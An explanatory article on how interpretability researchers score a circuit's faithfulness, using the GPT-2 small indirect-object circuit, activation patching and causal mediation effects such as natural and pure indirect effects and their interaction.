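# Measuring how faithfully a circuit explains a neural network's behaviour

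## Circuits, interventions and what faithfulness means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computations. One of its central ideas is the circuit, a part of a network that researchers propose as the explanation of one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. A circuit is faithful to the extent that it captures how the network actually produces that behaviour. Researchers usually measure this by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking how much of the behaviour remains.

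### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between token positions, and the MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

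These components communicate through what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each position has one. It starts out as the token's vector, and every component reads from it and adds its own output back in. If h(ℓ) stands for the state of the stream after layer ℓ, then

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + outputs of the heads in layer ℓ + output of the MLP in layer ℓ

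The final state is therefore the input vector plus the sum of every component's output. A last step converts that state into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Although the outputs are added together, each one depends non-linearly on the component's input, so one component's effect on the answer can depend on the other components' outputs.

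This structure lets researchers draw the network as a computation graph, in which the nodes are components and each edge carries one component's output to one later component. Because the stream keeps everything that earlier components wrote, each component has an edge to every component after it. GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges when the nodes are its 144 heads, 12 MLP layers, input and output. Many researchers also split each head's input into three (the query and key, which determine which positions the head reads from, and the value, which determines what it copies), which raises the count to 32,491.

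A circuit is a set of these components or edges, and its complement is everything else in the network. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, that the complete graph is by definition a full causal account of how the output arises. But it is useless as an explanation, since it only restates the network. They therefore want an explanation to be not only faithful but also sparse, meaning that it uses as little of the graph as possible.

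### One task, two prompts

In the standard example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification. The task is to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, whose name occurs twice. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that is repeated, and giving the one that is left.

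To measure the behaviour, Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A positive value means that the network gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56 and was positive 99.3% of the time. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name's probability averaged 49%, because the network also assigns probability to words that are neither name. The logit difference excludes those words, so a component that raises both names' logits equally does not change it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference over probability partly because probability can miss components that push against the right answer.

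A clean prompt is a sentence that triggers the behaviour. Researchers pair it with a corrupted prompt, a very similar sentence without the trigger. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This prompt keeps the grammar, the store and the flowers, but no name repeats, so it has no single right answer. The logits for "Mary" and "John" should be about equal, since neither name appears.

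Other corruptions would also work, but they would reveal different parts of the computation. If the second "John" were changed to "Mary", the right answer would flip to "John". Both prompts would then contain a repeated name, so comparing them could not show where the network detects that a name is repeated. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several corruptions of this sentence and the property each one traces. They explain that, in general, the method only finds components that deal with the difference between the two prompts.

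The method is patching, which replaces a component's activation (its output during a run) with its activation from another input. For example, to patch head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero), the experimenter runs the network on the corrupted prompt and saves the head's output. The experimenter then runs the clean prompt, replaces the head's output with the saved one, lets all later components recompute, and measures the new logit difference. This is called noising because it puts corrupted activations into a clean run. Denoising puts the head's clean activation into a corrupted run.

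A head can appear much more important under denoising than under noising. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched head 9.9 in both directions on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Noising it lowered the logit difference by 0.29 on average, while denoising it raised the difference by 2.58, almost nine times as much. Noising tests whether the network can do without the head while everything else works normally, and denoising tests how much the head restores when everything else is processing the wrong sentence.

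To test a circuit, researchers run a clean prompt, overwrite every component outside the circuit at once, and see what the circuit can still do. The replacement values can come from a corrupted prompt, or they can be averages or zeros. Any such replacement is called ablation. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

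| Group | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal the repetition and its position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
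| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally, but take over when the name movers are disabled |

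Wang and colleagues supported the labels with evidence besides patching. For example, they found that 59% of the name movers' attention went to the indirect object on average. They also simulated each name mover attending entirely to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Other parts of the circuit are less firmly established, so where it ends is partly a matter of judgement. Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers and assigned the heads whose effect then passed a 2% threshold to the backup group. They call this choice arbitrary, and only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers.

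The size of the circuit also depends on how one counts. It contains 18% of the network's attention heads. But Wang and colleagues include each head only at the token positions where it performs its function in the circuit, and by that count the circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Neither figure includes the MLP layers, which they left running throughout. Disabling every MLP layer after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, which means the network gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The behaviour therefore depends on those layers, but the circuit does not explain what they do.

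GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards and the task is narrow, but according to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, this circuit is still the most common benchmark for methods that locate behaviours inside language models. They consider it the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic model.

### Faithful or merely plausible

The explanation in the table is easy to follow and matches how a person might solve the puzzle, but neither fact is evidence that GPT-2 small works this way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that are easily confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the network reached its output. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.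 A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge will act on it.

They conclude that human opinion should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the network would already understand the network and not need the explanation.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an example, a description of the indirect object circuit by GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. It is fluent and mostly right, though it credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the subject's logit at the final position. In Wang and colleagues' account, these heads act a step earlier by changing what the name movers attend to, which then affects the logit. Both versions sound sensible, and a reader can't tell from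 the text alone which is right. Wang and colleagues had experimental evidence for theirs. When they patched only the connections from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to "John".

A faithful explanation should also lead to correct predictions about new inputs. If the network relies on detecting repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the network then preferred "John" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. This is decent evidence that the network detects duplicate names. It is much weaker evidence for the particular 26 heads, and Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

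### Why faithfulness needs a score

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be graded rather than judged as yes or no. An explanation is an approximation, they reason, so it discards information and will disagree with the network on some inputs. If a single counterexample makes an explanation unfaithful, every method will eventually fail, and the test can't be used to tell good explanations from bad ones. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want researchers to be able to say when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or range of inputs.

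The argument has a gap, because an explanation might discard only what never affects the behaviour and so lose nothing that matters. Such exact circuits exist in toy transformers that researchers compile from a known program, where the program shows which edges the task needs. For networks that learn from data, though, experience supports Jacovi and Goldberg. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Even the circuit in the table, which took long manual work to find, recovers 87% of the network's logit difference by its discoverers' own measure, so a yes-or-no test would reject it just as it would reject 26 heads picked at random.

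Jacovi and Goldberg left open how to build a graded measure of faithfulness. Circuits make this fairly easy because a circuit, unlike a verbal explanation, can be run. Researchers can ablate the rest of the network and measure how much of the logit difference remains. But this measurement compares outputs, while faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense concerns the process that produces them. Inferring faithfulness from outputs requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without endorsing it.

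Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical network with two identical sub-circuits that run in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit that consists of just one of them reproduces the output perfectly but leaves out half of what the network does.

Researchers want a faithfulness score to show how much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for, and which of two competing circuits explains that behaviour better. A measure could show how much each circuit accounts for without showing which is the better explanation.

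## Splitting a behaviour into direct and indirect effects

Researchers use causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics and epidemiology, to work out how much of a behaviour one component accounts for. It divides the effect of a cause on an outcome into an indirect effect, which passes through an intermediate variable called the mediator, and a direct effect, which does not. In a network, the cause is the change from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and the outcome is the logit difference. The mediator is the component or set of components that researchers patch.

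### Where the method comes from

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked how to separate an exposure's direct effect on a disease from its indirect effect through an intermediate variable. They showed that the usual method, adjusting statistically for the intermediate variable, can give a biased answer. They also showed that when the exposure and the intermediate variable interact to cause the disease, the two effects cannot be separated even in a trial that randomises both the exposure and a treatment that blocks the intermediate variable.

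The definitions that interpretability researchers use go back to *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001). In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them. The aspirin may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The direct effect of the drug is fairly easy to define, because we can imagine giving the drug while keeping each patient's aspirin at the level they would take without it. The indirect effect is harder to define, because we can't stop the drug from acting directly by holding something else constant. Pearl instead imagined withholding the drug and giving each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. Any change in the patient's condition must then come from the aspirin.

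He called these effects "natural" because the mediator takes the value it would naturally have for that patient, rather than a dose the experimenter picks. In denoising, the corrupted prompt corresponds to withholding the drug, and the component's clean activation corresponds to the aspirin the patient would have taken if given the drug.

### Four runs of the network

Let Y(input, mediator value) be the logit difference when the network runs on one of two prompts with the mediator M set to its activation from either prompt. This gives four possible runs.

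| Run | Notation | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Y(clean, clean) | Runs the clean prompt and changes nothing |
| Noised | Y(clean, corrupted) | Runs the clean prompt with M's activation from the corrupted prompt |
| Denoised | Y(corrupted, clean) | Runs the corrupted prompt with M's activation from the clean prompt |
| Corrupted | Y(corrupted, corrupted) | Runs the corrupted prompt and changes nothing |

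Every effect in mediation analysis is a difference between these runs:

- The total effect is TE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted). It needs no patching.
- The natural indirect effect is NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted), the loss from noising M.
- The pure indirect effect is PIE = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted), the gain from denoising M.
- The pure direct effect is PDE = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted), the part of the behaviour that appears on the clean prompt even though M still has its corrupted activation.
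- The interaction is INT = NIE − PIE, or written out, Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, clean) + Y(corrupted, corrupted).

Components after M recompute in every run, so both indirect effects include whatever M's output sets off further along.

Authors use these names for different quantities. This list follows Vaidvanathan and colleagues, whose convention goes back to Robins and Greenland. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the PIE in this list. Some epidemiologists call the NIE, as defined above, the "total indirect effect", a term that appears in *Causation, mediation and explanation*, a review of a textbook by Tyler VanderWeele.

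### Two networks small enough to work by hand

Suppose two networks each have only two components, M and B. Both components have the value 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and neither affects the other. The first network's output is Y = 2M + B + 3MB. The second network's output is Y = M + B − MB, which equals 1 if at least one component is 1.

| Run | M | B | Y = 2M + B + 3MB | Y = M + B − MB |
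|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(clean, clean) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Y(clean, corrupted) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y(corrupted, clean) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y(corrupted, corrupted) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, TE = 6 − 0 = 6. Noising M lowers the output from 6 to 1, so NIE = 5. Denoising M raises it from 0 to 2, so PIE = 2. The direct effect is PDE = 1 − 0 = 1, and INT = 5 − 2 = 3. M therefore accounts for 5/6 of the behaviour (83%) when measured by noising and 2/6 (33%) when measured by denoising.

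In the formula, M adds 2 on its own, B adds 1 on its own, and another 3 appears only when both are on. The gap comes from those 3 units. Noising M removes them along with M's own 2, because B is still on. Denoising M restores only M's own 2, because B is still off. Both percentages are correct, but reporting either one without the direction of patching leaves out essential information.

The second network is a minimal version of the case that Wang and colleagues imagined, in which two sub-circuits can each produce the answer. Noising M leaves the behaviour unchanged because B still supplies the answer, so NIE = 0. Denoising M restores the whole behaviour, so PIE = 1 and INT = −1. TE and PDE are both 1. A researcher who only noised components, one at a time, would discard both M and B, although the network needs at least one of them.

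Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small is more like M in this second network. It has a much larger effect under denoising than under noising, and its interaction is about −2.3.

At the opposite extreme, one of Pearl's examples has a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. Pearl points out that the drug has no natural direct effect, because it does nothing without the aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing either, the PIE is also zero. The drug still cures the patient, but entirely through its interaction with the aspirin. Denoising would not detect a component of this kind, however much the network depended on it.

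### How the parts add up

The total effect can pass through an intermediate step. Starting from its definition, add and subtract the noised run:

TE = [Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)] + [Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)]

The first bracket is the NIE and the second is the PDE, so TE = NIE + PDE. Since NIE = PIE + INT, it follows that

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

In the first toy network this gives 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, and in the second 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Percentages can mislead in cases like the second, where M's pure effect and the direct effect are each 100% of the total and the interaction is −100%.

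The denoised run would work equally well as the intermediate step. The total effect then splits into the PIE and a different direct effect, Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean), which equals PDE + INT. The two splits differ only in which part includes the interaction. Pearl derived the same result in a different form, in which the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. He admits that this looks strange. In a linear model, though, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect, so the formula reduces to the familiar rule that direct and indirect effects sum to the total.

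VanderWeele went further and split the total effect into four. His decomposition needs one more ingredient, a fixed reference value for the mediator, which the researcher chooses. Call it m*. Then

TE = CDE(m*) + INTref(m*) + INTmed + PIE

The controlled direct effect, CDE(m*), is the effect of changing the prompt while M stays at m*. The reference interaction, INTref(m*), is how much the direct effect changes when M moves from m* to its corrupted value. The mediated interaction, INTmed, is the same quantity as INT above, because *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives it the same four-term formula.

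*The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* puts the four parts in medical terms. Smoking might cause strokes without involving the venules (small veins), which is the controlled direct effect. It might interact with the width the venules would have had without smoking, which is the reference interaction. It might also widen the venules, and the widening might do harm only in smokers (the mediated interaction) or in anyone (the pure indirect effect). The first two parts make up the direct effect, and the last two make up the NIE.

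The choice of m* changes how the effect is divided between the first two parts but doesn't change the others. In the first toy network, suppose the researcher fixes M at 0, its value on the corrupted prompt. Changing the prompt then raises the output from 0 to 1, so CDE(0) = 1 and the reference interaction is zero. If the researcher fixes M at 1 instead, the output rises from 2 to 6, so CDE(1) = 4 and the reference interaction is −3. Their sum is still the PDE of 1. Patching M with its own corrupted activation is equivalent to choosing the m* that makes the reference interaction zero, so three parts are enough for most work on circuits.

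In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue that mediated interaction can carry useful clinical information, although statisticians have often regarded it as a nuisance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that it can be informative about networks too. The toy examples support this view, because the sign of INT distinguishes a component that needs a partner from one that has a substitute, which neither the NIE nor the PIE can do alone.

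### Why a network is easier to study than a patient

In medicine, these quantities mostly can't be measured. To find the PIE for one patient, a doctor would have to learn how much aspirin the patient takes while on the drug, then observe the same patient, untreated, taking exactly that amount. But the doctor can only learn that amount by giving the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated. Pearl, crediting Robins and Greenland, notes that randomly dividing patients into two groups doesn't help, because the experiment must match each patient with their own behaviour under the other treatment.

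Epidemiologists therefore rely on assumptions. Naimi and colleagues (2014) review the objections, which centre on cross-world counterfactuals such as Y(corrupted, clean), which combines an outcome from a world without the treatment with a mediator value from a world with it. Estimating such a quantity from separate groups of people requires an assumption about how the two worlds relate, and nobody observes both. Some statisticians prefer to avoid these quantities, and *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation without them, so that future randomised trials can test its claims.

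A researcher with access to a network's activations can measure the cross-world quantity directly by denoising M. The weights are fixed, so the same prompt gives the same activations every time and can be rerun as often as needed. Four runs give all the effects exactly for a given pair of prompts, with no assumptions about unobserved behaviour.

Even when a researcher measures every run exactly, the average over a whole task still depends on which prompts they sampled and on whether the two prompts in each pair differ only in the intended way. Exact measurement also doesn't settle whether M's share in the first toy network is 33% or 83%. The researcher can compute both numbers and must decide which one answers the question, whereas in medicine the difficulty is getting such numbers at all.

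### The recanting witness

Pearl also wanted to measure effects along a chosen set of paths through a causal graph, but he left open which of these effects researchers could estimate. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) answered this question in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*.

In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, for which patients take antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose a researcher wants the effect of AZT with the antibiotics route switched off, so that antibiotics affect survival only as they would have without AZT. Pneumonia must then take two values at once. It has its value with AZT along the route straight to survival, and its value without AZT along the route through antibiotics.

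Avin and colleagues call a variable a recanting witness if the cause reaches it by an open path and it has both an open path and a blocked path to the outcome. They chose the name because the variable has to take one value for the open path and another for the blocked path. They proved that when a graph contains a recanting witness, experiments can't in general determine the effect along the open paths.

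The proof uses two small models, restated here as pneumonia cases. In the first, AZT causes pneumonia in two of every three patients and prevents it in the third. In the second, one patient in three has pneumonia regardless, one never has it, and one has it only on AZT. In both models, a third of untreated patients and two thirds of treated patients have pneumonia, so no trial can distinguish the models. Yet AZT changes the outcome for every patient in the first model and for only one in three in the second. An effect that depends on a patient's outcomes both with and without AZT can therefore differ between the models, even though every experiment gives the same results.

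Headaches, another side effect in the example, do not cause this problem. They affect survival only through painkillers, so a researcher can block that path without assigning headaches two values.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component of a transformer. Head 9.9, for example, reads the state of the stream after layer 8, and the same state also flows past the head into the later layers. Isolating the path through the head requires the stream to deliver the clean version of that state to the head and the corrupted version to everything else, so the state is the witness. The same holds for every other attention head and MLP layer, because each reads from a stream that continues past it.

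This would make the effect unmeasurable in a patient, but denoising a network does what the definition requires, because it gives the head its clean activation while the stream that bypasses the head stays corrupted. The result still needs careful interpretation, because later layers combine the two routes non-linearly, so the head's effect can depend on whether the rest of the stream is clean or corrupted. The researcher measures the PIE when the rest of the stream is corrupted and the NIE when it is clean.

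A witness makes interaction possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the first toy network lacked its last term and computed only Y = 2M + B, a route would still bypass M, yet noising and denoising would both give 2. Avin and colleagues likewise note that researchers can determine the effect in linear models despite the witness. Transformer layers are far from linear, so researchers have to measure the interaction in each case.

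### The first application to language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias. In one example, they gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that", and it gave "she" a probability of 22.4% as the next word and "he" 3.1%. They measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it, which is 0.14 here. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

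They then ran the original sentence again with one component's activation taken from the edited sentence. Following Pearl, they called the result the natural indirect effect. It corresponds to the PIE because they treated the edit as the cause. The label depends on that choice, since the same two runs would give an NIE with the opposite sign if a researcher counted the original sentence as the clean prompt.

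To study individual neurons, Vig and colleagues filled 17 sentence templates with 169 professions, giving 2,873 sentences. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training. To study attention heads, they used longer sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They changed "she" to "he" in these sentences and patched the heads' attention weights.

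The effect was concentrated in a small part of the network. On Winobias, a standard set of such sentences, patching 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all neurons. Vig and colleagues also found that many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect. The total combines contributions in both directions, so 10 heads can match it even though many of the others also affect the result.

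Vig and colleagues also compared the effect of patching all components at once with the sum of the effects of patching each one separately. For heads, the two differed by between 0.7% and 11.3% across the models. The difference was much larger for neurons. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while patching all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons act synergistically while heads work mostly independently.

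Some of that synergy probably comes from measuring bias as a ratio of probabilities, which grows exponentially with the logit difference. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to the logit difference and don't interact. Each one alone multiplies the ratio by 2.72, an effect of 1.72. Together they multiply it by 7.39, an effect of 6.39, which is almost twice the sum of their separate effects, 3.44. On the logit scale, they would show no interaction. INT therefore depends on the unit of measurement as well as on the network, and the neurons' effects are large enough that this distortion could be large too.

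For heads, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects roughly summed to the total, which surprised them because the model is so non-linear. They showed that this follows if patching a head has the same effect whichever sentence the rest of the network is processing, which is the no-interaction assumption, NIE = PIE. They tested the assumption by plotting the two quantities against each other for every head and every Winobias sentence. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and passed through zero, so the two agree well on average. But the line explained only 78% of the variance, so the assumption can be noticeably wrong for particular heads and sentences.

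Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the agreement to the prompts. Changing "she" to "he" barely alters the sentence, so the head's activation and the rest of the stream change only slightly, and a non-linear network is close to linear over small changes. The corrupted prompts for the indirect object task replace all the names, and on those prompts head 9.9 shows a large interaction.

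## Turning effects into a faithfulness score

A faithfulness score compares what a circuit does alone with what the whole network does. Let m be an output measure averaged over many prompts, such as the logit difference. Let N be the whole network, C the circuit, and ∅ the empty circuit, which is the network with everything ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the standard form:

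score = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

The researcher measures m(C) with everything outside the circuit ablated. The faithfulness score is the amount of behaviour the circuit recovers divided by the amount to be explained.

A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty network. A score of 1 is ideal and means the circuit's average output equals the whole network's. A negative score means the circuit moves the output away from the right answer. A score above 1 is not better than 1, because it means the circuit outperforms the network instead of matching it. In that case, the complement must contain components that, on balance, work against the behaviour.

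Real circuits can score well above or below 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied ambiguous openings such as "After the politician signed the bill", which could continue with a comma or "was". They built circuits from learned features in Pythia-70m, a small language model. The circuit for this kind of sentence scored 3.48, and the one for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song" scored 0.20. They took both scores as evidence that the circuits were missing important features. The circuits had 65 and 155 features, and a score near 1 would have required many hundreds.

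### The 87% and its missing baseline

Wang and colleagues used a simpler calculation, in effect dividing m(C) by m(N) and leaving out m(∅). They ran the 26-head circuit with the other heads ablated, and its average logit difference was 0.46 away from the full network's 3.56. That gap is 13% of 3.56, so they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the network's performance.

The two formulas agree only if the empty network's score is zero. Suppose the full network scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty network 2. The simple ratio is 75%, but the circuit recovers only half of the score lost to ablation. Leaving out the empty network's score probably matters little for the indirect object task. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that replacing all 144 heads' activations with corrupted ones lowers the logit difference by 3.68, which leaves it close to zero.

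In other cases, the baseline matters a lot. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test in which the replacement values produced states unlike any that the model's later layers normally process. The model's margin for the right answer fell from 1.13 to −0.79. The simple ratio would be −70%, which suggests a harmful circuit. According to the paper, the circuit "keeps nothing", and a score with a baseline would be roughly 0.

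### Deriving the score from mediation

Suppose every replacement value comes from a paired corrupted prompt, and ablating everything includes the input's connections to later components. The empty network then gives the same output as the corrupted run, so m(N) − m(∅) = TE.

Now treat the complement, K, as the mediator. Running the circuit alone means running the clean prompt with K noised, so the output lost is m(N) − m(C) = NIE(K). Substituting both into the score gives

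score = (TE − NIE(K)) / TE = 1 − NIE(K)/TE

The score is thus defined by what happens when the researcher noises everything except the circuit. To express it as an effect of the circuit itself, we need a further assumption, which is that the circuit and the complement work in parallel and neither reads from the other. Noising K then leaves every component of the circuit at its clean activation. The network is in the same state as in a corrupted run with the circuit denoised, so m(C) − m(∅) = PIE(C) and

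score = PIE(C)/TE

A researcher can also remove the circuit and keep its complement by noising C in a clean run. The share of the behaviour lost is then NIE(C)/TE, whether or not the circuit and its complement work in parallel.

In the first toy network, Y = 2M + B + 3MB, let the circuit be M and the complement B. Noising B lowers the output from 6 to 2, so the standard score is 1 − 4/6, or 33%, the same share that denoising M gave. Removing M instead gives a share of 83%. The standard score is the lower of the two because it measures what M can do without B.

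The same calculation works for GPT-2 small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that noising the heads outside the 26-head circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44, and noising the circuit itself lowers it by 4.75. They patched only the heads, so the drop from noising all of them, 3.68, replaces TE. The circuit's score is 1 − 1.44/3.68, or 61%, which is lower than 87% at least partly because they ablated the heads outside it differently. The drop from noising the circuit is 4.75/3.68, or 129%, of the drop from noising all the heads. The network does worse without the circuit than without any heads because the remaining heads push it towards the wrong name.

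### When the circuit reads from what was ablated

The parallel assumption fails in most real circuits. Suppose component A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, component D copies A, and the output equals D. If the proposed circuit is D alone, scoring it by noising A makes D recompute and copy the 0, so the output is 0 and the score is 0%. Denoising D in a corrupted run instead sets both D and the output to 1, so PIE(D)/TE is 100%.

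The formula 1 − NIE(K)/TE still holds here because noising A removes the whole output. The second formula fails because D's clean activation already includes A's contribution. A circuit containing only the name mover heads would have the same problem, because their clean activations reflect the S-inhibition heads' effect on which tokens they ignore.

Miller and colleagues note that patching a circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run lets information from the clean prompt reach the circuit along edges outside it, whereas noising the complement's edges in a clean run prevents this. Published studies use both tests to measure faithfulness, but a circuit missing its early stages can pass the first and fail the second.

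### Problems inherited from the proportion mediated

Statisticians call an indirect effect divided by a total effect the "proportion mediated". The faithfulness score is one minus the proportion mediated by the complement, so it has the same weaknesses. Miočević, O'Rourke and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, note that this proportion is the most commonly reported effect size in mediation research, although it needs samples of about 500 to be reliable. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, found 21 papers that reported it from smaller samples.

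One weakness is that the proportion becomes very large when the total effect is near zero. Suppose the empty network gives 0 on two prompts. On the first, the network's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3, so the score is 75%. On the second, the network's is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, so the score is 10,000%. The two scores average about 5,000%. Miller and colleagues found prompts on which the GPT-2 circuit scores tens of thousands of percent.

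Averaging the outputs before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 4/4.01, or 99.8%. This score looks good only because the circuit's errors, about 1 on each prompt, cancel out.

Averaging the effects before taking their ratio doesn't help when the average total effect is tiny. In a medical example, *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* reports a total effect of −0.0019 on a liver enzyme and an indirect effect of −0.0033. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives 174%. The study's own estimate, which summarises many simulated draws of the ratio, is 38%, with an interval from −66% to 77%.

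The proportion also falls outside the range from 0 to 1 when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent's step has a direct effect of −0.10 and an indirect effect of +0.40. The total effect is 0.30, so the proportion is 4/3. A step that acts only through its mediator scores exactly 1, so ranking by this proportion would place it below the step whose direct effect partly cancels its indirect effect.

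If a circuit adds 4 to the logit difference and its complement, the rest of the network, subtracts 1, the network's total is 3 and the circuit scores 4/3, or 133%. The complement, scored as a circuit, gets −33%. GPT-2 small has attention heads that lower the logit difference, called negative name movers, and leaving them out of a circuit tends to raise its score.

When effects have opposite signs, statisticians mostly don't report the proportion. The mediation software *manymome* computes it only if all the effects have the same sign, and Mahale treats the share as undefined in the other cases and reports how many there were. This rule would work poorly for circuits, because components that oppose the right answer are part of what researchers want to explain. A better option is to report m(N), m(C) and m(∅) alongside the score. Readers can then see whether a strange percentage comes from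 a small denominator or from opposing effects, and whether a circuit that explains 90% of an effect is explaining one too small to matter.

### Which output to measure

The score also depends on which measure is used for m. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 50%, "John" 2% and all other words together 48%, while the circuit gives them 5%, 0.2% and 94.8%. Suppose also that the empty network gives the two names equal probabilities. Common choices of m then give the circuit different scores.

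| Measure | Network | Circuit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.22 | 3.22 | Score of 100% |
| Probability difference | 0.48 | 0.048 | Score of 10% |
| Accuracy, choosing between the names | Right | Right | Perfect agreement |
| KL divergence | | | 0.87, where 0 is a perfect match |

The circuit makes "Mary" 25 times as likely as "John", exactly as the full model does, but it puts much less probability on names overall. Only the probability difference reflects that loss. Which measure is better depends on whether producing a name at all is part of the behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain.

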